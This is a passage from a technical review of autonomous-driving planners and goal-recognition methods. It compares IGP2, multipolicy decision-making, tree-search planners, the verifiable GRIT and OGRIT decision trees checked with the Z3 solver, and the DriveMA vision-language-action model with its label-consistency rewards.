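Albrecht and colleagues tested the planner in the same four simulated scenarios they used to test goal recognition, with 100 randomized instances of each. They compared IGP2 with four variants. "Likeliest goal only" assumes that every other car has its most probable goal and takes the most probable trajectory to it. "Constant velocity" uses the same tree search without goal recognition, and assumes that each car will finish its current maneuver and then follow its lane at the same speed. "Averaged velocity" differs from "constant velocity" only in using each car's average speed over the past 2 seconds. "Conservative" is the constant-velocity planner with a stricter "give way" maneuver that always waits until all oncoming vehicles on the priority lanes have passed. The table shows average driving times in seconds.

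| Planner | S1: car cuts in, then exits | S2: junction | S3: roundabout | S4: queue at a light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGP2 | 5.97 | 7.24 | 8.54 | 10.83 |
| Likeliest goal only | 5.99 | 7.23 | 8.36 | 10.40 |
| Constant velocity | 6.04 | 9.80 | 10.49 | 12.83 |
| Averaged velocity | 6.01 | 11.31 | 10.49 | 13.59 |
| Conservative | 6.01 | 12.89 | 10.90 | 16.78 |

IGP2 gains almost nothing in S1, where every planner changes lanes to get past the slowing car. IGP2 starts the lane change earlier but arrives at most 0.07 seconds sooner. In S2, it takes 44% less time than the conservative planner because it pulls out while the other car is still waiting to turn, as in the earlier junction example. In S4, IGP2 recognizes that a driver is holding back to leave a gap and merges in front. This takes 35% less time than the conservative planner, which waits until that driver gives up and closes the gap.

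The conservative planner lacks IGP2's goal recognition and also has the stricter "give way". The constant-velocity planner differs from IGP2 only in its predictions, so comparing IGP2 with it better isolates the effect of goal recognition. IGP2 saves 2.6 seconds over that planner in S2 and about 2 seconds each in S3 and S4. This is still a substantial gain for a single junction, but three of the four scenarios were built around an opening that a car can use only if it correctly infers another driver's intentions, and they don't measure how often such openings occur.

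The tests in two simulated towns are less selective. Each town covers 0.16 square kilometers and has crossings, roundabouts and roads with two to four lanes. The ego vehicle could see 50 meters, and the simulator kept eight other vehicles with random goals in or near that range. IGP2 and the conservative planner each drove ten random routes per town and completed all of them. IGP2 was substantially faster because it changed lanes early and entered junctions where the conservative planner waited. Albrecht and colleagues did not run the constant-velocity planner in the towns, so the less strict "give way" may account for some of the time saved.

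The variant that considers only the most likely goal was slightly faster than IGP2 in S3 and S4 because it did not drive more cautiously to allow for unlikely goals. To test the risk of this, Albrecht and colleagues changed the two scenarios so that the other car slows down as if to exit or stop, then suddenly accelerates and drives straight on. With the variant, the other car ran into the ego vehicle in 2–3% of instances. The full IGP2 had no collisions because it still assigned some probability to the other car driving straight on, so some of its simulations included the crash.

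This supports planning over several goals, though the crash counts are small. If there were 100 instances of each scenario, as in the main tests, a 2–3% crash rate means two or three crashes, and a planner with no crashes in 100 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 3%. The changed behavior was also still on IGP2's list of possibilities, which made the test easier than one with, for example, a car reversing out of the roundabout.

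### Simulating complete policies without a tree

Multipolicy decision-making is older and simpler than IGP2. *Multipolicy Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving via Changepoint-based Behavior Prediction* (Galceran, Cunningham and colleagues, 2017) gives the car a short list of complete driving policies: follow the lane, change left, change right, and, at intersections, turn left, turn right, go straight or yield. Much like IGP2's maneuvers, each policy has a check for whether it can start and a program that drives the car and responds to surrounding traffic.

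About once a second, the system samples sets of policies for the nearby cars from a probability distribution, with one policy per car in each set. It then simulates 10 seconds of traffic for each of its own policies paired with each sampled set, scores the results, and selects the policy with the highest expected score. The simulated cars react to each other. If the ego vehicle cuts in front of a van, for example, the van's policy makes it brake, which may affect the car behind it.

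The scores in the highway test combine distance to the goal, distance from the right-hand lane, sharpness of steering, and a penalty for staying in a lane that is about to end. The system rescales each measure to a range from 0 to 1 across the simulations. If the simulations hardly differ on a measure, the system ignores it, because rescaling would make a trivial difference decisive.

To predict the other cars, Galceran and colleagues use changepoint detection, a statistical method that Albrecht and colleagues later suggested for IGP2's maneuver detector. The method divides the last 30 seconds of a car's movement into stretches that each fit a single policy, then estimates the car's current policy from the latest stretch. On 67 real trajectories recorded by a test car's sensors, it identified the policy with over 85% accuracy when given half of the trajectory, but did poorly when given less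 than 30%.

The same method can detect driving that fits no policy on the list, a problem IGP2 leaves open. It flagged two bicycles and a bus on an unusually wide turn, but did not flag any of three ordinary cars. The system did not yet use these warnings to drive more carefully.

Unlike Albrecht and colleagues, Galceran and colleagues also tested their planner on a real car, a Ford Fusion with four lidar scanners. The Ford started in the right lane of a three-lane road, behind two other cars. One stayed in the right lane, and the other moved to the center lane and then to the left lane. The Ford waited until the second car began to leave the center lane, then moved into that lane, passed both cars and returned to the right lane. The test shows that the method can run on a car in real time and use a prediction to time a lane change. But it covers a single staged scenario, and Galceran and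 colleagues say that larger tests in real traffic are needed to judge whether the planner's decisions are correct.

In the simulated version of the passing test, simulating only the most likely policy for each other car changed the system's decision 3% of the time, compared with running the full set of simulations. Adding the cases in which two policies were almost equally likely removed all the errors. This result is consistent with IGP2's collision test and suggests that a planner may need to consider only a few of the less likely possibilities.

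The rewards of the policies are as easy to read as the values in IGP2's tree, but they can mislead. About 10 seconds into the real drive, "follow lane" had a higher reward than "change left", yet the car continued to change lanes, which would look like a mistake to someone who saw only the rewards. The car continued because the system does not interrupt a lane change once it has started. The difference in rewards was also partly an artifact, because the lane-change policy computes its path as if the car were starting from the center of a lane, and the car was between two lanes.

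The method's main limitation is that it simulates one policy at a time. A lane change can become lane following once complete, but the system cannot plan to change left, overtake, and then change right for an exit. Galceran and colleagues proposed branching searches through policies as future work, and IGP2's tree does this for the ego vehicle. The list of policies can also be extended. *MARC* (2023), a later multipolicy planner, includes policies for bypassing an obstacle and for moving to one side within the lane, which would help with the van parked half across the line.

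In their town tests, Albrecht and colleagues included a baseline modeled on multipolicy decision-making. It simulates each macro action followed by "continue" and picks the macro action with the highest estimated reward. The baseline finished none of the routes because it often took a wrong turn.

This is not a test of the original system, for three reasons:

- The original receives driving directions to its destination as an input, which leaves much less room for wrong turns.
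- It predicts other cars from their recent history and lets them react to each other, while the baseline assumes constant velocity.
- Its policies and scores are its own, including the penalty for lanes that end, while the baseline uses IGP2's macro actions.

Galceran and colleagues tested the full planner only in the passing scenario, with three policies, so it is unknown whether the original would have completed the routes.

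The baseline's failure is more informative about search depth. The conservative planner also assumes constant velocity, but it searches up to five macro actions deep, and it finished all 20 routes. The only other difference between the two is the stricter "give way", which can hardly explain why the baseline took wrong turns. A planner that has to find its own way through a series of junctions therefore seems to need to look several macro actions ahead.

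### Tree search since IGP2

More recent work supports looking further ahead. In *An Extended Horizon Tactical Decision-Making for Automated Driving*, Essalmi, Garrido and Nashashibi (2025) introduce COR-MCTS, a tree search over six named maneuvers: change left, change right, stop, and keep lane while accelerating, holding speed or decelerating. They compare it with their earlier planner, which evaluates single maneuvers over a fixed 5 seconds.

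In both published scenarios, the ego vehicle is behind a car driving at 20 km/h on a road with a limit of 50 km/h. In the first, the left lane is about to end, and in the second, the ego vehicle's exit is coming up. The 5-second planner overtakes both times, getting stuck in the ending lane in the first scenario and missing its exit in the second. COR-MCTS stays behind the slow car in both.

This shows that the tree search can detect a problem more than 5 seconds away, but overtaking is the wrong choice in both scenarios, so a planner that never overtook would also have passed. Galceran and colleagues handle the ending lane without a tree, using their penalty for such lanes. That works for a problem an engineer has foreseen, but a deeper search needs no special rule for each case, provided that its score reflects the consequences once the simulated car reaches them.

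COR-MCTS also scores plans differently from IGP2. IGP2 computes a reward only at the end of a simulation, while COR-MCTS gives every simulated situation a value between 0 and 1 for safety, comfort, adherence to traffic rules and other factors, so a plan can be rewarded before it reaches the goal. COR-MCTS then chooses the maneuver with the highest accumulated value, which favors maneuvers that the search has tried often. IGP2 chooses the maneuver with the highest current value, so one lucky simulation near the end of a search can affect its choice more.

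The search stops after one second or 50 nodes (simulated situations). Trying every pair of maneuvers would take 43 nodes, so the search can look far ahead only along a few branches. The median running time is 114 milliseconds with pruning, which cuts off unpromising branches, and 196 without. Essalmi and colleagues have tested COR-MCTS only in their own simulator and leave interaction with other road users to future work.

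IGP2 also models interaction only partly. It draws the other cars' trajectories before each simulation begins, so a simulated driver can slow down behind the ego vehicle but cannot decide to change lanes because of it. *Planning by Simulation* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reruns a learned prediction model at each new point in the search tree, so its forecasts for other cars account for the ego vehicle's simulated moves. This probably makes the simulated futures more realistic, but an engineer can no longer trace another car's simulated behavior to a named goal. The ego vehicle also chooses among fifteen target speeds instead of maneuvers.

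Tree search has also been used on public roads, though to choose levels of jerk rather than maneuvers. In *TreeIRL*, Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe a planner from the company Motional that drove 268 miles autonomously in Las Vegas. To their knowledge, these were the first public-road tests of any planner based on MCTS. In the search, the simulated car chooses one of five levels of jerk every half second for 8 seconds. This gives 5¹⁶ possible sequences, or about 150 billion, but the results stopped improving after about 400 simulations. The chosen configuration took about 10 milliseconds on a laptop.

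The search can be this small because the planner controls only the car's speed along the center of its lane and does not consider lane changes. Limiting the planner this way can therefore make tree search fast enough for a car without maneuvers. But maneuvers are best at describing the decisions this planner leaves out, such as which lane to use and which exit to take.

The tree search only supplies 100 candidate trajectories, and a neural network trained on 1,360 hours of expert human driving selects the most human-like one. Safety drivers took over about once every 18 miles because they judged the car's driving unsafe, compared with once every 8 miles when the tree search made the choice alone. The network seems to have improved the driving, but the values in the tree can now explain only why a trajectory was among the candidates, not why the car took it. To save time, the search also uses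 only the most likely prediction for each other vehicle, a simplification that led to collisions in the IGP2 experiments.

*Motion Planning in Compressed Representation Spaces* (2026) replaces the hand-written options with tokens, which are unnamed units of movement that a model learned from data. The planner searches over these tokens, and maneuvers appear only in the objective. In one experiment, the search first had to produce a given number of lane changes and then keep the car close to the center of its lane, and it succeeded almost every time. In an experiment with left turns, a broader search sometimes made the results worse, because it produced more left turns where none was available. IGP2 would not simulate such a turn, because the start condition of "exit left" rules it out.

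## Recognizing goals with decision trees that can be checked by proof

IGP2 infers another driver's goal by planning routes to every goal the driver might have. This takes a lot of computation, and the planner is too complex to prove how it will behave in untested situations. *GRIT* (Brewitt, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2021) replaces the planner with decision trees, which work like flowcharts of yes-or-no questions. People still decide which goals are possible and which facts about the traffic the questions can use. Recorded driving determines the questions, their order, and how much each answer counts. The output is a probability for each goal, as in IGP2, but the trees are simple enough that a program can prove claims about their predictions for every possible input.

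### Nine features and forty-seven trees

For each goal a car might have, GRIT computes nine features, which Brewitt and colleagues chose because people can easily interpret them. Two depend directly on the goal: the length of the remaining path and whether the car is in the correct lane. Three describe the car's own motion: its speed, acceleration and angle in the lane. The other four are the distance and speed of the vehicle in front and of an oncoming vehicle.

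Reaching the same exit can require quite different driving depending on where a car comes from. At Heckstrasse, a German T-junction, a car from the west reaches one of the exits by going straight on, while a car from the north has to cross several lanes of traffic. GRIT therefore gives each goal a type (straight on, turn left, turn right or U-turn) and has a separate tree for every combination of goal and type, 47 in all for the four sites in the study. A single tree covering all of a goal's types would be larger and harder to read. The types resemble IGP2's maneuvers, but they are only labels, so nobody has to write a path, a speed rule or an end condition for each one.

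A standard algorithm called CART builds a tree from recorded moments when cars could have reached the goal, each paired with where the car actually went. It finds the question that best separates cars that went to the goal from cars that did not, then repeats this within each branch. Brewitt and colleagues prune branches that add little and allow at most seven questions in a row.

Each leaf, the end point of a series of answers, has a likelihood:

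*L* = *w*₁*n*₁ / (*w*₁*n*₁ + *w*₀*n*₀)

Here *n*₁ is the number of samples at the leaf that went to the goal, and *n*₀ is the number that went elsewhere. The weights *w*₁ and *w*₀ correct for the fact that some goals are much more popular than others. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 samples went to the goal and 800 did not, and that a leaf contains 30 of the former and 60 of the latter (the numbers are invented). The weights are 1,000/200 = 5 and 1,000/800 = 1.25, so the likelihood is 150/(150 + 75), or 0.67. Most cars at this leaf went elsewhere, but the leaf is still evidence for the goal, because it contains 15% of the cars that went there and only 7.5% of the others. (GRIT also adds a small constant to the counts so that a rare case doesn't get a likelihood of exactly zero.)

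Before any questions, the likelihood is always 0.5. Every branch then has a weight, which is the likelihood after the answer divided by the likelihood before it. Multiplying 0.5 by the weights along the way gives the likelihood at the leaf. Brewitt and colleagues publish the tree for going straight on at Heckstrasse, and one of its leaves needs only two answers:

0.5 × 1.97 × 0.30 ≈ 0.29

Going straight on has a likelihood of 0.29. The car is in the correct lane for it (weight 1.97), which alone would have raised the likelihood to 0.985. But the car also points more than 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees, to the left (weight 0.30), which lowers the likelihood because a car that points left in its lane may be about to turn left.

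GRIT computes such a likelihood for every goal and, like IGP2, uses Bayes' rule to turn these into probabilities. Each goal's prior is how often cars in the training data had that goal. A goal with a likelihood of 0.29 can still be the most probable if most cars go straight on or the other goals fit even worse.

### Accuracy and speed compared with the alternatives

Brewitt and colleagues tested GRIT on recordings of real traffic at four sites. Heckstrasse, Bendplatz (a crossroads with marked exit lanes) and Frankenberg (an unmarked crossroads) came from the inD dataset, and Neuweiler (a roundabout) came from the rounD dataset. They kept one recording from each inD site for testing, typically about 20 minutes long. They marked the goals by hand and discarded cars that reached none of them, so each remaining car's true goal was always one of those marked.

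They compared GRIT with four other methods:

- An LSTM, a kind of neural network that processes sequences, received the raw record of the car's movement and output goal probabilities directly.
- GR-ESP used a larger neural network to generate 100 possible futures for the car and counted how many ended nearest each goal.
- IGP2 used its usual inverse planning.
- GRIT without trees, an ablation, ignored how the car was driving and used only the priors of the goals it could still reach.

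Accuracy here is the share of samples in which the true goal received the highest probability.

| Method | Accuracy | Fast enough for real time? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Highest overall | Yes, the fastest |
| GRIT | Similar to the LSTM at Heckstrasse and Bendplatz, slightly lower at Frankenberg and Neuweiler | Yes, second fastest |
| IGP2 | Lower than GRIT and the LSTM | No |
| GR-ESP | Well below the other methods until the car has almost arrived | Yes |
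| GRIT without trees | Lower than GRIT, and does not improve as the car drives on | Yes |

On these four sites, using readable trees reduced accuracy little or not at all. Where the LSTM did better, Brewitt and colleagues suggest that it extracts information from the raw trajectory that the nine features leave out. For example, the features include a car's current speed but not how long it has been slowing down. Neural networks are not automatically more accurate, since GR-ESP did worse for most of each drive than the ablation, which uses only where cars usually go.

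The comparison between GRIT and IGP2 is harder to interpret, because some of the gap may come from IGP2's implementation and not from inverse planning itself. IGP2's planner sometimes found no plan to the true goal and so gave it a probability of zero. Its priors were also coarser, with one for each goal instead of one for each goal and type. In addition, IGP2 had no training data from these junctions, while GRIT and the LSTM were trained on other recordings of them.

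IGP2 was by far the slowest method because it has to plan, while GRIT only computes its features, which takes most of its time, and checks a few conditions in a decision tree. The LSTM was faster than GRIT, but that comparison is less informative because the neural networks ran on graphics cards and GRIT ran on an ordinary processor.

### How a solver proves a claim about a tree

An accuracy figure is an average over a test set, so it does not guarantee the result in any particular case. Brewitt and colleagues note that showing a self-driving car to be safe by testing alone would require billions of miles of driving, citing *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They instead use formal verification, which proves that a claim about a system holds under all the conditions the claim covers.

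Translating the trees into logic makes it possible to check them by proof. Every question and every leaf gets a variable that is true if the car's features lead there. The first question's variable is always true. The variable at the end of a question's "yes" branch is true if the question's variable is true and its condition holds, and the one at the end of the "no" branch is true if the question's variable is true and its condition fails. The leaf whose variable is true sets the likelihood, and Bayes' rule is added as an equation. Features that cannot differ between goals, such as the car's speed, must have the same value in every tree.

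Brewitt and colleagues then add the negation of the claim they want to prove and run Z3, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions at once. If no values can, no input violates the claim, which proves it. If some can, Z3 returns them as a counterexample.

Checking claims by proof works well for trees because they have few possible outputs. There are infinitely many combinations of speeds, angles and distances, but a tree with at most seven questions in a row has at most 2⁷ = 128 leaves. A claim that compares two goals therefore involves at most 128 × 128, or 16,384, pairs of leaves. Checking a claim took an average of 65.2 milliseconds per tree.

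| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Heckstrasse: a car in the lane for turning left is always most likely to turn left | Proved |
| Heckstrasse: a car in the lane for going straight on is always most likely to go straight on | Failed |
| Heckstrasse: a car in the lane for going straight on always has a probability above 0.2 of doing so | Proved |
| Heckstrasse: the prediction never becomes less certain as the car gets closer to its goals | Failed |
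| All sites: being in the correct lane never lowers a goal's likelihood | Proved for 43 of 47 trees |
| All sites: if a car has stopped, an oncoming vehicle never lowers the likelihood of a goal across that vehicle's lane | Proved for 44 of 47 trees |

### Reading a counterexample

When the claim about going straight on failed, Z3 returned a counterexample in which the car was in the correct lane, 78 meters from the straight-on goal, and pointing about 2 degrees to the left, with a speed of zero and an acceleration of −1. GRIT assigned a likelihood of 0.049 to going straight on and 0.924 to turning left. Brewitt and colleagues conclude that the prediction was sensible and their claim was too strong, because a car that slows down far from the junction and points left is probably going to turn left.

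The final probabilities were 0.201 for going straight and 0.799 for turning left, so the counterexample is almost exactly at the proved bound of 0.2. Dividing these probabilities by the likelihoods shows that the priors must have been about 0.83 and 0.17. With equal priors, the probability of going straight would have been only 0.05. The bound therefore depends heavily on how many cars went straight in the training data. If roadworks sent more traffic to the left and engineers updated the priors, they would have to check the bound again.

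The counterexample also includes a car that has stopped but is still decelerating, which a real car can do for an instant at most. Z3 treats speed and acceleration as unrelated numbers unless someone adds constraints describing how cars move. This makes the proofs stronger, since they cover physically impossible situations as well as possible ones, but a claim can fail because of a situation that would never occur.

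The published tree also has an oddity that Brewitt and colleagues do not discuss. It gives any car in the correct lane that points more than 3 degrees to the left a likelihood of 0.29 of going straight on, whatever its speed. The car in the counterexample points less far to the left but has a likelihood of 0.049. Turning it further left would therefore make going straight on look more likely, when it should look less likely. The cause may be that each question splits the training samples into smaller groups, so neighboring leaves can have different likelihoods for no good reason. Such an error would be very hard to find in a neural network, but an engineer can find it in this tree by comparing two published numbers.

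The four trees that failed the lane test raise a similar problem. In one counterexample, a car in the wrong lane for a turn was driving slowly, and Brewitt and colleagues consider a high likelihood of turning reasonable because the car may have slowed down to turn. But this doesn't explain why an otherwise identical car in the correct lane should have a lower likelihood, which is what the claim ruled out. The tree may be wrong here. Brewitt and colleagues defend the model's output in every counterexample they discuss, and engineers who always do this will not find faults by verification.

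### What the proofs cover

A proof applies only to the formula given to the solver, which can be narrower than the sentence that describes it. In the appendix, the formula for the claim about oncoming vehicles covers a car with a speed below 1 whose nearest vehicle in front is exactly 100 meters away and traveling at a speed of 20, although the claim's wording suggests any stopped car with a clear road ahead. The formula compares an oncoming vehicle 20 meters away with one 100 meters away, which represents an empty lane, so the result for 44 of 47 trees does not apply to an oncoming vehicle at 40 meters. Engineers could check a range of distances instead, which would probably still be quick with trees this small, but some of the 44 trees might then fail.

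The solver could also be wrong. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study in verifying a drug-dosing neural network, points out that SMT solvers are generally not proven correct, so a bug in one could invalidate a proof. This is a smaller worry for GRIT than for most systems, because a short program could check every pair of leaves independently.

These proofs cover only the predictor and do not show that the car is safe. The bound of 0.2 is useful to a planner like IGP2's, which samples the goals of other cars in each simulation. If going straight on always has a probability above 0.2, the chance that 30 simulations all leave it out is about 0.1% (0.8³⁰). This matters because, in IGP2's collision tests, the variant that ignored unlikely goals sometimes crashed. But the planner can still make a bad choice with a good prediction. The cameras may also place the other car in the wrong lane, in which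 case the proof applies to the wrong position. And the driver may do something that is not on the list of goals.

Within these limits, proofs can still contribute to a safety case, because a regulator could check a proof that rules out certain absurd predictions. Kuznietsov and colleagues argue in their review that driving cannot rely entirely on black-box systems because nobody can currently certify them as safe, though two of these researchers also worked on GRIT.

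### Can neural networks be verified too?

The claim by Brewitt and colleagues (2021) that this kind of verification was not possible with deep learning models is now too strong. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on an annual contest in which programs try to prove or refute claims about neural networks within a time limit. They still call neural network verification an open problem, but the winning program, α,β-CROWN, supports transformers and recurrent networks, which include LSTMs. The LSTM in the GRIT study was small by current standards, with a single layer of 64 units followed by a hidden layer of 725.

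Stating the claim for that LSTM may be harder than proving it. "In the correct lane" is one of GRIT's nine inputs, so an engineer can write a claim about it in one line of logic. The LSTM receives a sequence of raw vehicle states, so the engineer would first have to define all the sequences that amount to being in the correct lane. Features that people can read therefore help with verification as well as explanation.

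Other researchers have given neural predictors a different guarantee, robustness, which means that a small disturbance in the input cannot change the prediction too much. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (Bahari, Saadatnejad et al., 2024) modifies such models to make their predictions provably robust to noisy observations and deliberate attacks. *TrajRS* (2026) provides this kind of guarantee for pedestrian prediction by smoothing an existing model's output. Robustness is valuable when sensors are noisy, and GRIT doesn't guarantee it, since a tiny change in a car's angle can move the car to a different leaf of the decision tree. But a robust predictor can be consistently wrong, and robustness doesn't ensure that its predictions follow a rule such as "cars in the turning lane usually turn".

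### OGRIT: missing information

GRIT assumes that the ego vehicle can see every car nearby. If a parked van hides the oncoming lane, GRIT has no value for the distance to an oncoming vehicle. Its trees are also specific to particular exits at particular junctions, so they can't be used elsewhere. *Verifiable Goal Recognition for Autonomous Driving with Occlusions* (2022) introduces OGRIT, a successor that addresses both problems.

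OGRIT first determines which areas are hidden from the ego vehicle. Using a top-down view of the scene, it marks the area behind every vehicle and building as hidden, out to 100 meters from the ego vehicle. Everything beyond 100 meters also counts as hidden. As a result, eight of OGRIT's features can have missing values, including the speed of an oncoming vehicle and the number of roundabout exits a car has to pass on the way to its goal. Each of the eight has an extra yes-or-no feature, called an indicator, that is true when the value is missing.

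A tree can test the speed of an oncoming vehicle only after the indicator shows that the ego vehicle can see the relevant lane. If the lane is hidden, the tree uses other tests instead. OGRIT therefore never needs to estimate a missing value, and its reasoning stays readable.

This rule complicates training. CART picks the single best question at each point, and knowing whether a van hides the oncoming lane usually doesn't help much in predicting where another car is going. CART might therefore never pick that question, and so never reach the useful one about oncoming traffic. To address this, OGRIT scores the indicator and the feature together and subtracts a small penalty for adding two questions instead of one. It adds the indicator if the pair beats the best single question.

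The developers tested OGRIT at the four sites from the GRIT study, treating each recorded vehicle as the ego vehicle and computing what it could have seen. They measured the average probability that each method gave to the true goal. At these sites, OGRIT did nearly as well as a version of itself that had access to the hidden information. It did better than IGP2 at every site except Heckstrasse, and the LSTM was again the most accurate overall.

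OGRIT also beat GRIT at all four sites, but GRIT was at a disadvantage because the developers had removed from it every feature that could be missing. The largest gap was at the Neuweiler roundabout, where the number of exits matters a great deal. Drivers there rarely leave by the road they entered by, and they rarely take the first exit, because a slip road is quicker.

OGRIT takes an average of 26 milliseconds per inference, compared with 4.9 for GRIT, because it also finds the hidden areas and computes the indicators. It is still fast enough to run in real time.

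### Do the trees carry over to new junctions?

OGRIT has one tree for each of seven goal types, such as "exit left" (leave a higher-priority road) or "enter right" (join one), and uses the same trees at every site. It finds the possible goals by searching the road map, so nobody has to mark them by hand. So in principle, the trees can work at a junction they were not trained on.

In the only test of OGRIT at an unfamiliar site, it was trained on seven roundabouts from a third dataset, OpenDD, and tested on another roundabout, Neuweiler. It clearly outperformed IGP2, which needs no training and so does equally well at familiar and unfamiliar sites. The LSTM was more accurate than OGRIT, especially once a car had completed about 60% of its drive.

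For this test, however, the developers limited OGRIT to a single feature, the angle between the car's direction and the goal, because this feature generalized well. If they judged that by the results at Neuweiler, the test somewhat overstates how well OGRIT generalizes. This angle is never missing, so the test did not involve OGRIT's treatment of hidden areas, and a tree that uses only this angle can't explain much. The result suggests that a simple tree can transfer from some roundabouts to another, but it does not show that the full trees can, or that any of the trees would work at an unfamiliar crossroads.

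The full trees give more detailed explanations, but they take some care to read. Each weight measures the effect of an answer given the answers before it, so a list of weights is not a ranking of causes. In one example, leaving a roundabout by a certain exit has a likelihood of just 0.0003. The path to the exit is shorter than 85 meters (weight 1.32), the car points more than 0.61 radians, or 35 degrees, to the right (weight 0.05), and the path is longer than 35 meters (weight 0.01). Being more than 35 meters from an exit is normally no reason to rule it out. It counts against the exit here because the car has already turned sharply right, presumably to leave somewhere else.

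The developers also checked three claims about OGRIT with Z3, two of which they proved:

- At a junction where a car can go straight on or exit left, hiding the oncoming lane never makes the prediction more certain, if all other features stay the same.
- In a roundabout, a goal is never more likely when OGRIT knows it to be the fourth exit than when the exit number is missing. The proof covers only cars exactly 50 meters from the goal that point straight along their lane.

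The failed claim was that a car stopped at a junction should be more likely to be turning right into the main road when the ego vehicle cannot see oncoming traffic than when it can see that there is none, since a hidden car might explain the stop. Z3 found a counterexample in which another vehicle had stopped 8.5 meters in front, which explains the stop equally well. The inequality in the printed formula for this claim is reversed. This is probably only a misprint, but with the same error in its input, the solver would have tested the opposite claim.

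OGRIT considers only what the ego vehicle can see, not what the other driver can see. A driver who slows down because a hedge blocks their view may therefore look like someone about to turn. The OGRIT paper also acknowledges that its list of goal types may be incomplete, and suggests that a later version report the goal as "unknown" when every likelihood is low. This would help with a driver looking for a parking space, for example.

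## Learned drivers that state a maneuver before a path

Several research groups now define only a short list of maneuver names and train a large neural network to learn when to use each maneuver and how to drive it, instead of writing out each one by hand. The network first outputs a maneuver-like label, called a meta-action, and then a path. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, describes meta-actions as discrete, meaningful driving decisions, such as "accelerate", "stop" or "change lane".

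The best argument for this design is that the label doesn't have to specify the exact path. A maneuver in IGP2 has to define how the car drives, whereas a learned driver can output "shift slightly left" and then generate whatever path gets it past a van parked half across the lane line. An engineer can still read the label, and a program can check the path against it more easily than against a paragraph of free text. Rules can also derive most of the labels from recorded driving. The obvious weakness is that a network can output a maneuver that doesn't match the path it generates.

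### How the network produces a label and a path

These systems are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take in camera images and text and generate text and driving actions. *DriveMA* (Zheng, Huang et al., 2026) trains Qwen3.5, a general model for images and text, to drive. The model receives the current images from three front-facing cameras, a route instruction such as "go straight", the car's speed and acceleration, and its motion over the past 4 seconds. It first generates a line of text with one longitudinal action (speed) and one lateral action (direction). It then generates a position for each of the next 5 seconds, also as text.

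A model of this kind generates text piece by piece, and each piece can depend on everything before it. The network can therefore use the maneuver label when it generates the first position on the path. But it can also use the images and the car's past motion, and it may learn to rely on those instead.

A meta-action specifies much less than a maneuver in IGP2. It has no start condition, so nothing prevents the network from outputting "left turn" where there is no road on the left. There is also no search tree with values for the alternatives, so an engineer can read the chosen action but not how the other options compared.

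### Deriving the labels from recorded driving

To train the network, Zheng and colleagues need a correct label for each recorded drive. DriveMA has four longitudinal labels, which come from fixed rules about the next 5 seconds of the human driver's trajectory:

| Label | Rule |
|---|---|
| Stop | Top speed at most 1.33 m/s, and both displacement and path length below about 1.96 m |
| Decelerate | Not "stop", and speed changes by −0.448 m/s or less per second |
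| Keep | Not "stop", and the change lies between the other two limits |
| Accelerate | Not "stop", and speed changes by 0.429 m/s or more per second |

The researchers found these limits by clustering the training trajectories by how they move. The limits are sensible, but the resulting labels can differ from what a reader would expect. A car that slows steadily from 10 to 8 m/s over 5 seconds is labeled "keep" because its speed changes by −0.4 m/s per second. A car that brakes for a pedestrian and then speeds up again could also be labeled "keep", because the rule uses only the overall trend.

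The ten lateral labels are straight, follow lane, turn left or right, change lane left or right, shift slightly left or right, reverse, and turn around. The rules treat a path as nearly straight if the car's heading changes by at most 15 degrees and the car never moves more than 1.5 meters sideways. They label such a path a slight shift if it ends more than 0.75 meters to one side, and "straight" otherwise.

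Paths that bend further are harder to label, since a leftward path may be a turn, a lane change, or ordinary driving on a bend. For these paths, the rules list a few candidate maneuvers, and a visual model uses the camera images to pick one. The published table of rules doesn't cover a completed lane change, which moves the car a few meters sideways but leaves its heading almost unchanged. Such a path doesn't fit the nearly straight group, and the leftward and rightward groups require a heading change of more than 15 degrees. The accompanying text suggests that the direction of movement determines the group for these paths.

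### Checking a path against its label

DriveMA uses the same kind of rule to check the network's own output. It converts the generated path into a label and compares it with the label the network had already output. The check keeps all four speed labels but merges some of the direction labels: "straight" and "follow lane" become "forward", "turn left" and "change lane left" become "left", and likewise on the right. Zheng and colleagues merge these labels because the shape of a path is often not enough to tell a turn from a lane change.

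As a result, the network can output the label for a lane change and a path that turns left into a side street, and still pass the check. The check may also reject a correct path. A car that follows its lane around a left-hand bend changes its heading by more than 15 degrees, so the rules appear to count its path as "left", while its label, "follow lane", counts as "forward".

### Rewarding the network for doing what it announced

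After ordinary training on recorded examples, DriveMA still made mistakes of this kind. In one case, the car was waiting at a light that had turned green. The network output "accelerate" and then a path on which the car barely moved, apparently because the network was continuing the car's past motion.

Zheng and colleagues reduce such mismatches with reinforcement learning. They use a form of GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples several outputs for the same scene, here eight, and makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. DriveMA gives the label and the path separate rewards:

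*r*(label) = *R*(meta)

*r*(path) = *R*(traj) + 0.5 *R*(cons)

*R*(meta) measures whether the label matches the human driver's, *R*(traj) measures the quality of the path, and *R*(cons) measures whether the path passes the check against the label. Each reward is then compared with the average for the group:

*A* = (*r* − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A positive *A* makes that part of the output more likely.

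Scoring the label and path separately prevents a bad path from counting against a good label. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an output's correct label gets a reward of 1 when the group average is 0.5, and its poor path gets 0.4 when the average is 1.2. Standard GRPO would add the rewards and make both the label and the path less likely, because the total of 1.4 is below the average of 1.7. DriveMA makes the label more likely and the path less likely. Because the consistency reward applies only to the path, training also doesn't directly reward the network for choosing labels that are easy to match.

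### What the label contributes to DriveMA's score

The main test is Waymo's benchmark for end-to-end driving, which concentrates on rare and difficult scenes such as construction zones. Its rater feedback score measures how well a planned path compares with paths that people have rated. DriveMA scored 8.060 with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and 8.079 with 4 billion, both records at the time. The lead was small, since RAP, a learned planner without a language interface, had scored 8.043. On the benchmark's hardest subset, the smaller DriveMA scored 7.251, RAP 7.204 and the larger DriveMA 7.169. DriveMA no longer holds the overall record, since *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) reports 8.135 for a system built on Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model from NVIDIA.

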